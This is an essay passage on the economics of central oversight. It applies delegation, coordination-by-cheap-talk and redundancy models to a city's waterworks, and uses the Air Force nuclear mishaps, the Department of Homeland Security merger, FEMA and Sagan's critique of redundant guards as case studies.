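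So far the unit's effort has been fixed, but in the full model it depends on how closely the office watches. Investigating is a nuisance for the unit, and the unit benefits from it only when the office is ignorant and the unit gets its way. The unit therefore keeps working until (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), where *b* is the value to the unit of its favourite project and *g*′(*e*) is the burden of a little more effort. When *E* rises, the left side shrinks, so the unit investigates less.

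To see how large this effect could be, suppose the manager's chance of knowing what is wrong is proportional to the chance that the director doesn't know. (This follows if each extra bit of effort is steadily harder than the last.) A manager who has a 90% chance of knowing when the director's chance is 12% would have only a 41% chance when the director's is 60%. The chance that at least one of them knows falls from 91% to 76%, even though the director is five times as likely to know.

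The director may still prefer close control, because she gets her own choice more often. With these numbers, and ignoring the time it takes her, she gains from close control if the manager's favourite project is worth less than about 76% as much to her as her own favourite. If their aims are closer than that, she does better to leave him alone. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a superior should take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they will then believe she is too busy to interfere. That is sensible advice for a company looking for profitable ideas, but much less attractive for an office whose job is to stop contaminated water.

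The result reverses for some kinds of oversight. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. Skipping a required test is a wrong of this kind, so the director should check for it as often as she can. But no rule covers noticing that the river has begun to smell odd, which depends on a manager who thinks his observations will make a difference. Most central offices need the same people both to follow the rules and to notice problems that no rule covers.

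The unit must also decide whether to share what it knows. In the model, sharing information makes it easier for the office to investigate, and a well-informed office may overrule the unit. Suppose the director's favourite plan would be worth 70% as much to the Riverside manager as his own. If the manager has a 90% chance of knowing what to propose, he expects to do better when the director stays uninformed, so he keeps quiet. If his chance were only 50%, he would want her to find out. The units that know the most can therefore have the strongest reason to withhold information.

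An independent unit doesn't have this worry, because nobody can overrule it. In the basic model it never loses by helping the office learn, although Aghion and Tirole doubt this holds once money can change the unit's behaviour. When the unit and the office have close enough aims and sharing takes some effort, putting the unit under the office may increase communication. A director who wants to hear bad news should therefore care a lot about how her managers expect her to use it.

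Urgency also helps the units. In a version of the model where the superior investigates only after receiving a proposal, she checks less when delay does more harm. A manager with a plan the superior would dislike may therefore benefit from submitting it just before the deadline, unless she has learned to be suspicious of late proposals.

### Losing warnings on the way up

Aghion and Tirole leave organisations with many layers to later work, but simple arithmetic shows how warnings can be lost between layers. Suppose a warning from the checker at Riverside has to pass through the shift supervisor, the manager and the director's deputy, and each passes on 80% of what they receive. Of 100 warnings, 80 get past the supervisor, 64 get past the manager and 51 reach the director. She misses almost half, though none of the three has behaved very badly. Without the deputy, she would have received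 64.

Some loss is useful, since a director who read every warning from five waterworks would have no time to act on any of them. But it matters which warnings are lost. The calculation assumes that each person drops warnings independently. If all three suppress the same embarrassing 20, then 80 will reach her instead of 51, but the missing 20 may be exactly those she needed.

### The flight from Minot

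The US Air Force's nuclear forces are a good test because the Air Force put them under a single command after a serious failure, and outside experts kept examining the result. In August 2007 a B-52 bomber armed with nuclear missiles flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Management panel recommends changes*. Nobody had authorised moving the weapons, which PBS reports were six cruise missiles. The Air Force had also sent four sensitive Minuteman III missile parts to Taiwan in 2006 instead of helicopter batteries, and did not properly recover them until March 2008.

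In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, to find out what had gone wrong. It published its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), that September. At Minot, the procedures for accounting for, issuing, loading and verifying the weapons had broken down, so staff missed several chances in a row to notice the mistake.

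The task force traced the decline to the end of the Cold War. Until 1992, Strategic Air Command ran both the bombers and the land-based missiles. The Air Force then dissolved it, and the bombers and missiles eventually went to separate commands, each with other work to do. A base closure in 1995 split the specialist supply centre's duties among six organisations. About 12,000 nuclear-related items, including the type of part that went to Taiwan, moved into a system that treated them as ordinary goods. The task force concluded that no senior leader in the Air Force "owns" the nuclear mission.

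A joint headquarters above the Air Force, US Strategic Command, was already responsible for nuclear weapons. It began in 1992 with nuclear deterrence as its only mission. After it merged with US Space Command in 2002, it came to have eight missions, including space operations, missile defence and computer networks. The task force found that the command's leaders no longer had the time or resources to concentrate on nuclear weapons, and that they had assumed this work would keep running well without their attention while they set up the new missions. This closely resembles the uneven attention in the model, since the old mission seemed safe to ignore because it had run well while people were watching it.

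Inspections should have made up for some of this. But units passed all 18 of the nuclear safety and security inspections that the task force counted in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, and the flight took place near the end of that period. In the following year, with some inspections still to come, 13 of 16 units passed. These numbers are small, and the pass rate had varied before, falling to 5 out of 10 in 2003. Still, a perfect record just before such a failure casts doubt on the inspections.

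The inspectors' average experience in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007. Even for a "no-notice" inspection, units got 72 hours' notice, whereas Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour. A separate inspection, which tested whether a unit could carry out its wartime mission, had to happen only once every five years, so people could serve a whole assignment without seeing one.

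The commanders seemed not to know how bad things were. One told the task force it was a "shock" to learn that people were not following technical instructions. The task force replied, in effect, that he should have known because his own staff and inspectors examined this regularly. No Air Force leader told the task force about a recent mishandling of missile code components, and its members learned of it from the press. An office can also hide what it knows from outsiders.

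Skipping a layer had caused problems too. An intermediate headquarters, called a numbered air force, sat between the major command and each base's wing, its main operating unit. The intermediate headquarters' staff had shrunk, and wings often went straight to the major command, even about operations. The task force found that this weakened the intermediate commanders' sense of responsibility for what happened below them, although it should have meant that fewer warnings were lost on the way up.

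The task force recommended putting the bombers and missiles back under one major command by expanding and renaming Air Force Space Command. The Air Force instead created a new organisation, Air Force Global Strike Command, in 2009. The task force had also warned that reorganisation alone would not restore the nuclear mission.

### Malmstrom and the 2014 review

The first results looked good. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, sent a team to visit the nuclear forces between August and December 2012. Larry Welch, a retired general who had once led Strategic Air Command, chaired the team. The *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) described the forces as "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission".

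Early the next year, a scandal broke over missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who had cheated on their proficiency exams. *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014) lists it among several embarrassments that led Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to order new reviews. He chose Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey, to lead the independent one. Welch's earlier team had talked to people throughout the nuclear forces and still reported nothing of the kind, so blaming only the command for missing it would be unfair.

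The independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that the purpose of the exams had changed. They were supposed to establish whether an officer could do the job, but over time the scores came to affect careers heavily, and officers felt they needed the highest marks possible. When results looked too good, the tests were made harder, often with questions about fine points that people had to memorise. Some crews cheated. The reviewers thought this was plainly wrong but that the system had encouraged it.

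The exam was therefore a poor source of information for the command. Everybody knew that cheating was forbidden, but the ordinary argument that more monitoring improves conduct assumes that the superior is measuring the conduct itself. Headquarters could see scores, and officers had found a way to get high scores without the knowledge the scores were meant to show, so testing them more often in the same way would have produced more high scores.

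The Navy had a similar scandal at about the same time, among experienced sailors on the staff of a reactor training unit at Charleston, South Carolina. It involved an exam for an advanced qualification that they needed for promotion to chief petty officer, a senior enlisted rank. Nuclear propulsion training came under Naval Reactors, whose director was a four-star admiral, the Navy's highest peacetime rank. The reviewers found that the two cases had remarkably similar causes. Because a senior, well-established central office had much the same problem when careers depended on a test, it is hard to blame Malmstrom on the Air Force's command being too new or too junior.

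Staffing figures also misled headquarters. The reviewers repeatedly saw briefing charts that put staffing at 100%. In one case, which they called not unusual, the unit had only 40% of its authorised number of experienced technicians and supervisors but 140% of its apprentices. The chart was accurate because the total was near 100%. But the few experienced people were too busy keeping the weapons in service to train the apprentices, so the shortage would continue.

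A unit commander could have corrected headquarters' impression by lowering the unit's official readiness rating, but most were very reluctant to do so. The crews worked longer hours and found ways to work around broken equipment. Missile maintainers took extra test sets to remote sites in the hope that one would work. Headquarters saw that the missiles were on alert and concluded that things were acceptable. The reviewers found no reporting system through which senior leaders could learn how much strain this put on the people keeping them there. A warning can get lost even when nobody suppresses it, if the people at the bottom solve each day's problems themselves and report only the result.

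More inspections did not fix this. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and similar exercises, and it also received 59 visits from outsiders such as congressional delegations. An inspection of a nuclear wing could involve 90 inspectors in the United States and 150 in Europe. The reviewers found that preparing for inspections had begun to crowd out the work itself. One missile squadron commander complained that beyond a list of permitted actions, "everything else requires us to ask permission."

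That complaint fits but doesn't prove the model's prediction that close control discourages initiative. The reviewers relied mainly on interviews and their own professional judgement, and did not compare closely watched units with others. Some of the trouble also came from old equipment and a lack of money. But inspection had clearly increased after 2007, and senior leaders still had a poor idea of conditions at the bases.

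### What the single command improved

Global Strike Command did achieve something, despite what happened at Malmstrom. The missile and bomber wings had been in turmoil for about ten years before 2009, and the missile wings had passed between several major commands. By 2012, according to the Defense Science Board, a clear chain of command ran from the new headquarters through the wings to the squadrons. Morale was better than in 2010, partly because people now served in a command with no other mission. This was an obvious improvement on the problem at Minot, where nobody senior had been paying attention.

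Supplies improved as well. In 2010 some squadrons in Europe had to share one working truck for maintaining nuclear bombs and drive it between sites. By 2012 each squadron had its required two trucks, most of which worked at least partly. The Air Force had also begun to address a long-standing shortage of munitions maintenance staff. The 2014 reviewers agreed that the reforms after 2007 had significantly improved broken procedures and restored some needed discipline. Hagel's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (2014), records that both the internal and the independent reviewers considered the nuclear deterrent safe, secure and effective.

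It is uncertain how much of this came from the single command, because at about the same time the Air Force created a senior nuclear post at its headquarters and gave its Nuclear Weapons Center more responsibility for supplies. The Defense Science Board thought the better logistics support might depend on the people in charge and might not last after they left. It is easier to credit the reorganisation with the clearer chain of command, since that was its aim.

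The command had less success with problems that it could learn about but not solve. Technicians who found a mark on certain warhead parts had to stop work and ask laboratories under the Department of Energy whether it counted as damage. Over two years, the same harmless defect on the same kind of part stopped work 25 times, and each time the answer was that the part was usable. Nobody had yet changed the instructions to let the technicians decide. The laboratories and the Nuclear Weapons Center received nearly a thousand such reports a year, more than they could use well, and tracked them by hand.

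Reporting a fault could even mean extra work for whoever reported it. When one wing found 66 errors in a new set of instructions for loading weapons, it was told to fill in 66 separate forms, and a reply could take two years. A wing treated like that will probably be less willing to report the next mistake.

The independent reviewers of 2014 wanted Global Strike Command to have more influence, preferably by giving it a four-star commander like the Air Force's other major missions. That might help it win arguments about money and spare parts, but it would do little for a commander who still received a chart showing 100%. To address that, the reviewers proposed the more modest change of making readiness reports show how many people were qualified to do the work. They also wanted inspectors to report on how well headquarters was supporting the units, so that senior leaders would hear about their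 own failures too.

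## Common rules against local judgement

A director who knows exactly what is happening at every waterworks still has to decide whether they should all do the same thing. The strongest argument for putting one office over sibling units is that their decisions affect one another, and no unit suffers all the harm when those decisions don't match. But a rule chosen to suit the units on average may not suit any of them.

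### A worked example

Suppose Riverside and Wellfield pump into the same mains. River water needs stronger treatment than well water, so Riverside's best setting is one step above the city's standard (+1) and Wellfield's is one step below (−1). Each works bears a cost equal to the square of its distance from its best setting. Pipes also corrode where differently treated waters meet, which costs *d* times the square of the gap between the two settings, where *d* measures how much a mismatch matters. The council pays for the pipes, so neither manager bears that cost.

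If each manager chooses the best setting for their own works, they choose +1 and −1. The gap is 2, so corrosion costs 4*d*. If the director orders both to use the standard setting, the pipes are safe but each works is one step from its best, for a total cost of 2. The common rule is therefore better when *d* is more than 0.5.

A director who knew the conditions at both works could achieve a lower total cost than either the common rule or the managers' own choices. She would set Riverside at +*x* and Wellfield at −*x*, at a total cost of 2(1 − *x*)² + 4*dx*². This is lowest when *x* is 1/(1 + 2*d*), where it equals 4*d*/(1 + 2*d*). If *d* is 0.5, the common rule and the managers' own choices each cost 2, while her choices of +0.5 and −0.5 cost 1.

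The council could also do without a director and send each manager half of the corrosion bill. Each would then move towards the other, but not far enough, because he would still ignore the half he doesn't pay. If both know the conditions at both works, they settle at plus and minus 1/(1 + *d*).

| How much a mismatch matters (*d*) | Each works pleases itself | One rule for both | Each works pays half the damage | Fully informed director |
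|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.78 |

When *d* is 4, leaving the works alone costs eight times as much as even the crudest common rule. But most of that damage happens because neither manager pays for it. When each pays half, they do better than the common rule at every value of *d*, though only slightly when *d* is large. A council that worries only about corrosion might find it simpler to bill the managers than to hire a director. Billing is much harder when the harm falls on people outside the units, such as hospital patients, and nobody can agree on a price for it.

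### Why managers exaggerate

The last two columns of the table assume that whoever decides knows the conditions at both works. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) drops that assumption. In its economic model, each of two managers knows only his own unit's conditions, and each unit bears half the cost of a mismatch. Either the managers talk to each other and then decide separately, or both report to a headquarters that decides for them. Headquarters wants the lowest total cost, while each manager cares more about his own unit. Nobody can prove what he says or promise in advance how he will use what he hears, which economists call *cheap talk*.

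Suppose Riverside's true condition is +1. Its manager expects the director to move his setting towards Wellfield's, so he has a reason to tell her that the river is worse than it is. The more a mismatch matters, the further she will move his setting and the more he wants to exaggerate. If he cares only about his own works, the model implies that he would like her to believe the condition is 1.33 when *d* is 1, and 1.91 when *d* is 20.

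Riverside's manager would also exaggerate to the Wellfield manager, hoping to draw Wellfield's setting towards his own. But here a larger *d* has the opposite effect and reduces the exaggeration. When a mismatch is expensive for both of them, the Wellfield manager is already willing to move part of the way towards Riverside's setting, so Riverside's manager gains less by exaggerating. He would like the Wellfield manager to believe 4 when *d* is 1, but only 2.1 when *d* is 20.

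Both listeners know that he has a reason to exaggerate, so neither is fooled, but his reports become vague as a result. The listener can work out only that the true condition lies within a certain range, and that range is wider when conditions are more extreme.

When *d* is 1 and the managers care only about their own works, talking leaves the director with 8% of her original uncertainty (measured as variance) and each manager with 20% of his uncertainty about the other. When *d* is 20, the figures are 14% and 15%. The director always learns more than the managers learn from each other, but her advantage nearly disappears when coordination matters most. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) points out that better communication technology doesn't solve this, because the problem comes from the managers' motives.

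### When units do better without a centre

A manager always knows his own conditions exactly, so his decisions suit his unit better, but decisions made by headquarters always match each other better. Alonso and colleagues show that the units do better overall under local decisions if a mismatch matters little or the managers are not very biased. For managers who care only about their own units, a mismatch matters little enough when *d* is below about 0.4. If each manager gives his own unit's results less than 17/28 of the weight (about 61%) and the sibling unit's the rest, local decisions are better however much a mismatch matters. Decisions by headquarters are better when the managers are strongly biased and a mismatch matters a lot.

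The next table puts some numbers into their formulas. It sets the average cost under a fully informed director at 100, so any amount above 100 is due to poor information or selfish decisions.

| How much a mismatch matters (*d*) | Weight a manager gives his own works | Director decides | Managers talk, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 103.0 | 101.0 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 116.2 | 110.3 |
| 4 | 55% | 103.0 | 102.7 |
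| 4 | 100% | 114.7 | 123.3 |

Decentralisation can win when coordination matters a lot, but in the third row it wins by only 0.3 points, practically a tie. In the last row, the director wins by almost nine points. If a mismatch would do a council serious harm and the council doesn't know how selfish its managers are, it would therefore be safer with a director, at least in this model.

The result also depends on the two units being alike and deciding at the same time. If Riverside can set its treatment first and leave Wellfield to adapt, Riverside's manager will stay closer to his own best setting, and Wellfield's manager will exaggerate more to try to influence him. In that case, even slightly biased managers do worse than headquarters once a mismatch is harmful enough. Large differences in the units' size also favour headquarters.

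Alonso and colleagues offer General Motors as an informal example. Before 1918, some of its division managers had contracts that paid them a share of their own division's profits, however the company as a whole performed. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, left the managers in charge of their divisions but set up committees where they could exchange ideas, including one for engineers in 1923. The company also began paying bonuses based on both the division's profit and the whole company's. Sloan thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work.

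BP's exploration business did something similar in the 1990s. It had split into almost 50 units whose leaders concentrated on their own results, so it created peer groups and began to count help given to other units towards promotion. Both companies fit the theory, but people tend to write about arrangements that succeeded. Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions.

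The model leaves out two things that are important for an office that oversees dangerous work. One is that a real director may not have to rely on what the managers tell her. If she can send her own chemist to sample the river, the Riverside manager gains little by exaggerating, and much of the case against centralising no longer applies.

A real director may also not care equally about all the units. Suppose *d* is 4, and she knows everything but gives a cost at Wellfield only a tenth of the weight she gives the same cost at Riverside. She would set Riverside at +0.82 and Wellfield at +0.78. The two works would match almost perfectly and the pipes would hardly corrode. But the total cost would be 3.2, nearly all of it at Wellfield, compared with 2 under the crude common rule. An office can coordinate its units very well and still do harm if it cares mainly about one kind of work.

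### The Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security is the largest recent attempt to fix a coordination failure by merging agencies. The government formed it in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, from 22 agencies with nearly a quarter of a million employees. According to Cuéllar's *Running Aground* (2007), its ostensible purpose was to make these agencies focus more on countering terrorism.

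Some of the department's agencies plainly affected one another. Customs officers and immigration inspectors worked at the same border crossings, and a gap between them could let a dangerous person or cargo through. In the model's terms, *d* was large. But the department also took in the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, from the Department of Agriculture, and the Coast Guard, which protects fisheries and cleans up oil spills as well as guarding ports. The benefit to an animal-disease laboratory of being in the same department as airport security is much less obvious.

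In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) think the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security was so large partly because it gave the president more control over work unrelated to terrorism. They see parallels in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department. President George W. Bush at first opposed a new department, and they argue that he changed his mind partly to avoid being on the losing side of a major issue. He then asked for the largest possible department, although some of his aides had warned that such a big merger could itself harm security.

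He also insisted that the merger should not cost more money, so the agencies had to fund their new security duties from their existing budgets by doing less of their older work. Cohen and colleagues argue that the White House wanted the agencies to cut back this older work, since it also considered including the regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation. They admit they can't establish how far the president and his advisers planned it. A White House in a hurry after a terrible attack might also have made the department too big because it was afraid of leaving something out.

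### The Coast Guard's older work

The Coast Guard is the best-documented example of this crowding-out. Cuéllar reports that in the two years before the attacks it spent an average of 62% of its operating hours on work other than security. Afterwards, the hours that its ships, boats and aircraft spent on protecting marine life fell by a third, those on marine safety by 43%, and those on environmental protection by 64%. By 2005 its security hours had risen by 1,200%. Its yearly spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005.

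The merger did not cause all of this. The Coast Guard took on new security work within days of the attacks, and it would have had to guard the ports even without the merger. The large falls in hours appeared before it had finished moving to the new department. The average number of safety and environmental rules it issued had also already fallen, from about 3.8 a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration to 2.6 in the first two years under Bush. It fell to about 2 a year after the move.

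The department's defenders could also point out that the Coast Guard's total budget later rose, that it reported slightly more hours on some older duties, and that its officials said they were meeting several targets. Cuéllar thinks the targets were poor. One measured the protection of fish stocks by the share of fishing crews following the rules, but counted only vessels the Coast Guard had boarded. If it boarded fewer vessels and chose them differently, the figure could improve while more crews broke the rules.

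The merger probably did more to keep the older work from recovering than to start its decline. The secretary could now move resources among the agencies, and his political appointees knew that people would judge them mainly on terrorism. Congress had seen the danger. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department, and the final law included clauses to protect its older duties. But the same law let the secretary change priorities, and the administration created special offices for privacy and narcotics enforcement but none for safety and environmental work. By the department's own figures, the share of its resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006.

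### FEMA before and after Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters, was independent until the merger. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, many people blamed the new department for the slow federal response. Critics thought FEMA had lost its direct access to the president and become a minor part of an organisation preoccupied with terrorism. Representative Val Hoyle still made this argument twenty years later, saying FEMA had become "buried in layers of bureaucracy", according to KANW's *FEMA would be a Cabinet-level agency under bipartisan bill* (2025).

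The best reply is that the Coast Guard joined the same department at the same time and did very well in New Orleans. Cuéllar cites a Washington Post report that the Coast Guard rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded there, so being in the department evidently did not stop an agency from responding quickly.

However, the Coast Guard and FEMA do different jobs. The Coast Guard has its own boats and helicopters, and its crews can begin rescuing people without help. FEMA mostly has to get other organisations to act, so it probably loses more when its head has to go through a secretary to reach the president. Nobody can say how an independent FEMA would have handled Katrina, and the hurricane would have been a disaster however the agencies were organised. The merger may well have made the response worse, but the contrast with the Coast Guard makes it hard to treat it as the main cause.

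Congress afterwards strengthened FEMA's coordinating role (CBS News, *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*) but left the agency in the department. The question of competing missions arose again in August 2025. Hesson and Layne (2025) reported in *Trump administration shifts FEMA staff to ICE during hurricane season* that the department was sending FEMA employees to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another of its agencies, for 90 days to help ICE hire 10,000 new officers. The employees had a week to accept and could lose their jobs if they refused.

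A department spokesperson said that the transfers would not disrupt FEMA's critical operations. One purpose of a merged department is to move people to the most urgent job, which the Director of National Intelligence could not do as easily. But Deanne Criswell, a former head of FEMA, said earlier transfers of this kind had been voluntary and pointed out that FEMA was already short of staff. The transfers involved the people who vet local companies and workers after a disaster. Democrats on a House committee later called such diversions illegal (Frank, 2026, *House Dems say Trump border operations weakened FEMA*).

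*FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO, the congressional audit office, found in August 2026 that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters and had no strategic plan for its workforce. The merger is only partly responsible for FEMA's shortages, because the administration had talked about shrinking or closing the agency and could have cut an independent FEMA too. GAO's own summary, *FEMA Workforce*, also describes the staff shortages as long-standing.

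Being part of the department harmed FEMA more clearly in 2026. After immigration officers killed two US citizens in January, Senate Democrats refused to fund the department without changes to its law enforcement. From 14 February the whole department, including disaster relief and the Coast Guard, had no regular funding. KIOS's *Top five takeaways from Homeland Security budget hearings* (2026) reports that ICE could still pay its officers, because Congress had given it $75 billion separately the previous summer. The other agencies' employees missed pay until the president ordered the department to find the money. The dispute over immigration enforcement therefore hurt agencies that had no part in it more than it hurt ICE.

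Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said in May 2026 that FEMA's readiness was "stronger than ever". The official statement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report*, credited him with making FEMA leaner and faster despite more than 100 days in total without funding. A presidential council on which he sat blamed some of FEMA's problems on the many duties the agency had taken on over the years, such as vaccination during the coronavirus pandemic. The council's diagnosis resembles the critics', except that the extra work had come to FEMA itself.

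Members of both parties in the House want to reverse this part of the merger. In September 2025 the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill that would make FEMA a separate agency whose head sits in the cabinet. The full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026, according to *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026).

### Twenty years of integration

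GAO has followed the merger since the beginning, and in 2003 it put the work of combining the agencies on its High-Risk List of the government operations it considers most in need of attention. By 2017 it saw a lot of progress towards a unified department, according to Federal News Network's *Rebecca Gambler* (2017), but kept the work on the list. Two years later the department met three of the five conditions for removal. HSToday's *Important Progress Made, But More Work Needed to Strengthen DHS Management* reports that the department had committed leaders, a plan and a way to monitor the work, but had only partly shown that it had the capacity and was getting results.

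The department's defenders argue that a merger of this size was bound to take a long time and that the department has steadily improved. GAO narrowed its concern in 2023 after "substantial progress" in other areas, which supports their argument. They also have some reason to blame Congress, where many committees share oversight of the department, as O'Hara and Murphy (2019) complain in *Turf Wars*.

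The remaining problem from 2003 is information technology and financial management. Accounting should be one of the easiest areas to put under a common rule, since a fishery patrol and an airport checkpoint can record their spending in much the same way. But when GAO finished an audit in May 2026, the department had moved the Coast Guard to a modern financial system and was still preparing to move FEMA and ICE. FedScoop's *DHS data-migration guidance falls short as modernization project nears* reports that gaps in the department's instructions increased the risk of errors and delays. The department accepted GAO's recommendations.

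GAO added the delivery of disaster assistance to its High-Risk List in 2025 (GAO testimony, *Department of Homeland Security*, 2025). Other departments also do this work, so it would be unfair to blame the listing on the merger alone. DHS had 459 open GAO recommendations in March 2025 (HSToday) and 507 in July 2026 (Edwards, *GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations*, 2026). These totals depend partly on how many audits GAO carries out, so they are a poor measure of how well the agencies work together.

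They also don't measure whether the merger prevented any attacks, which was its purpose. GAO's reports are better evidence of whether the department can manage its own business, and some of its progress in doing so may be reversible. The department plans to spend at least $55 billion on programmes to buy ships, technology and other equipment. In October 2025 it dissolved a key office that oversaw such purchases, according to HSToday, and some of the programmes have lost up to a fifth of their staff.

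## One checker or several

The council may want all its waterworks to follow the same rules but be unsure how many people should check that they do. A central office often takes over checks that several units used to make separately. Reformers usually count this as a saving, although a second check that looks wasteful in an ordinary year may catch a mistake that the first misses.

### Landau's defence of overlap

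The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had once been on an airliner that made an emergency landing after rudder trouble, and the pilot told him afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for the fault. Landau noticed that engineers deliberately build in spare capacity, while administrators tend to treat two agencies with the same job as an embarrassment. He thought the American constitution also had built-in duplication, in its two legislative chambers and its overlapping federal and state governments.

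Suppose that checkers from Riverside, Wellfield and Hilltop each review any project that would change the city's water network, such as rerouting a main, and any of them can stop it. Each checker misses 10% of dangerous projects. The engineers reason that if these misses are independent, all three checkers will miss the same dangerous project 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. The council would then pay three salaries instead of one and let through a hundredth as many dangerous projects.

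Suppose a central office with better equipment did all the reviewing and missed only 3% of dangerous projects. It would be much better than any one of the checkers, but it would let through 30 times as many dangerous projects as the three together.

### When the same thing fools everyone

That calculation depends on the checkers making unrelated mistakes. Three people who trained at the same college and use the same test kit will probably overlook some of the same things. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. The flight from Minot looks like an example, because procedures across the base had decayed and staff then missed several chances in a row to notice the nuclear missiles.

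Suppose a fifth of each checker's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss the same projects. Then 2% of dangerous projects get past everybody for that reason. Each checker also misses another 8% for independent reasons, and all three do so together 0.08³ ≈ 0.05% of the time. The total is 2.05%, about 20 times the original figure and only slightly better than the central office's 3%.

If *s* is the shared part of each checker's misses, the three together miss

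0.1*s* + [0.1(1 − *s*)]³.

This simplifies slightly, because the unrelated misses can only occur on projects that the shared cause hasn't already hidden, but the difference is tiny here. The central office is equally good when the sum equals 0.03. Near that point the cubed term is only about 0.0003, so 0.1*s* is about 0.0297 and *s* is just under 30%. If the checkers share more of their misses than that, the council should prefer the central office.

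The council can estimate *s* before it decides by planting 1,000 known faults in old project files and giving the same files to two of the checkers. If each misses 100, the number missed by both should be 10 if their mistakes are unrelated, about 26 if 20% are shared, and about 35 if 30% are shared. The true shared part is probably higher than the test result, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones and the council can't plant faults that no one has thought of.

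Making the checkers less alike may also reduce the shared part. One could read the plans while another samples the water and a third follows hospital admissions. Three teams inside the central office would give less protection than three separate checkers if the teams all used the same software and wanted to please the same director.

### The cost of several vetoes

A checker can also object to a safe project. Suppose three independent checkers each wrongly object to 5% of safe projects, and a single objection blocks a project. All three approve a safe project 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time, so together they block about 14% of safe projects.

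| Number of checkers with a veto | Dangerous projects missed, if misses are unrelated | Dangerous projects missed, if a fifth of misses are shared | Sound projects blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 19% |

When checkers miss some of the same problems, a fourth checker still blocks sound projects but adds almost nothing to safety, because no number of similar checkers can bring the miss rate below 2%.

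Suppose the central office also raises false alarms on 5% of sound projects, and 50 of the next 1,000 projects are dangerous. On average, the three checkers would let through one dangerous project and the central office 1.5. But the checkers would block about 88 more sound projects, or roughly 185 for each extra dangerous one they stop. That could be reasonable if a dangerous project might poison the city, but not if the worst outcome were a week of cloudy water.

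The council could require two objections before it stops a project. That would cut false alarms to 0.7%, but if a fifth of misses are shared, nearly 4% of dangerous projects would get through, more than the central office would miss. A better compromise may be to let a single objection pause a project while someone looks again, at least when a pause does little harm.

Overlap also takes time and money from the people under review, even when nobody blocks anything. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that compliance costs for private contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. Counting only the checkers' salaries therefore underestimates the cost of keeping them all.

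### How extra checkers change behaviour

So far we have assumed that each checker works just as hard however many colleagues he has. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that people don't behave like backup parts in a machine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

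Adding a guard can introduce a common-cause failure, because the new guard may help the attackers. Suppose each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being a traitor who could defeat the whole system. With 10 guards, the chance that at least one is a traitor is about 1%, and with 50 it is almost 5%. The same concern applies to any extra checker who gets keys or passwords to do the job.

Sagan's second reason is that people relax when they believe somebody else is watching. Three fully independent checkers would do worse than the central office only if each one's miss rate rose from 10% to above 31%. If a fifth of their misses are shared, that threshold falls to about 14%.

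He also warns about *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. The managers at the waterworks might start submitting projects they have doubts about because they assume one of the three checkers will catch anything serious. If they submit 50% more dangerous projects, more will get through than under the central office, even though the checkers are as careful as before.

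The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how common-cause failure and overcompensation can combine. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber rings to keep hot gas in. The night before the launch, the rockets' manufacturer told NASA that if the first ring didn't seal, the second would. But the unusually cold weather stiffened both rings.

Sagan's critics accepted some of this but doubted its relevance. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little bearing on nuclear security and that planners should assess the risks of an attack instead. He has a point about guards, who fight as a group. Against ten attackers, the tenth guard is part of the force rather than a spare for the ninth. Checkers who review the same file one after another are closer to Landau's spare parts, so Sagan's argument may fit them better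 than guards.

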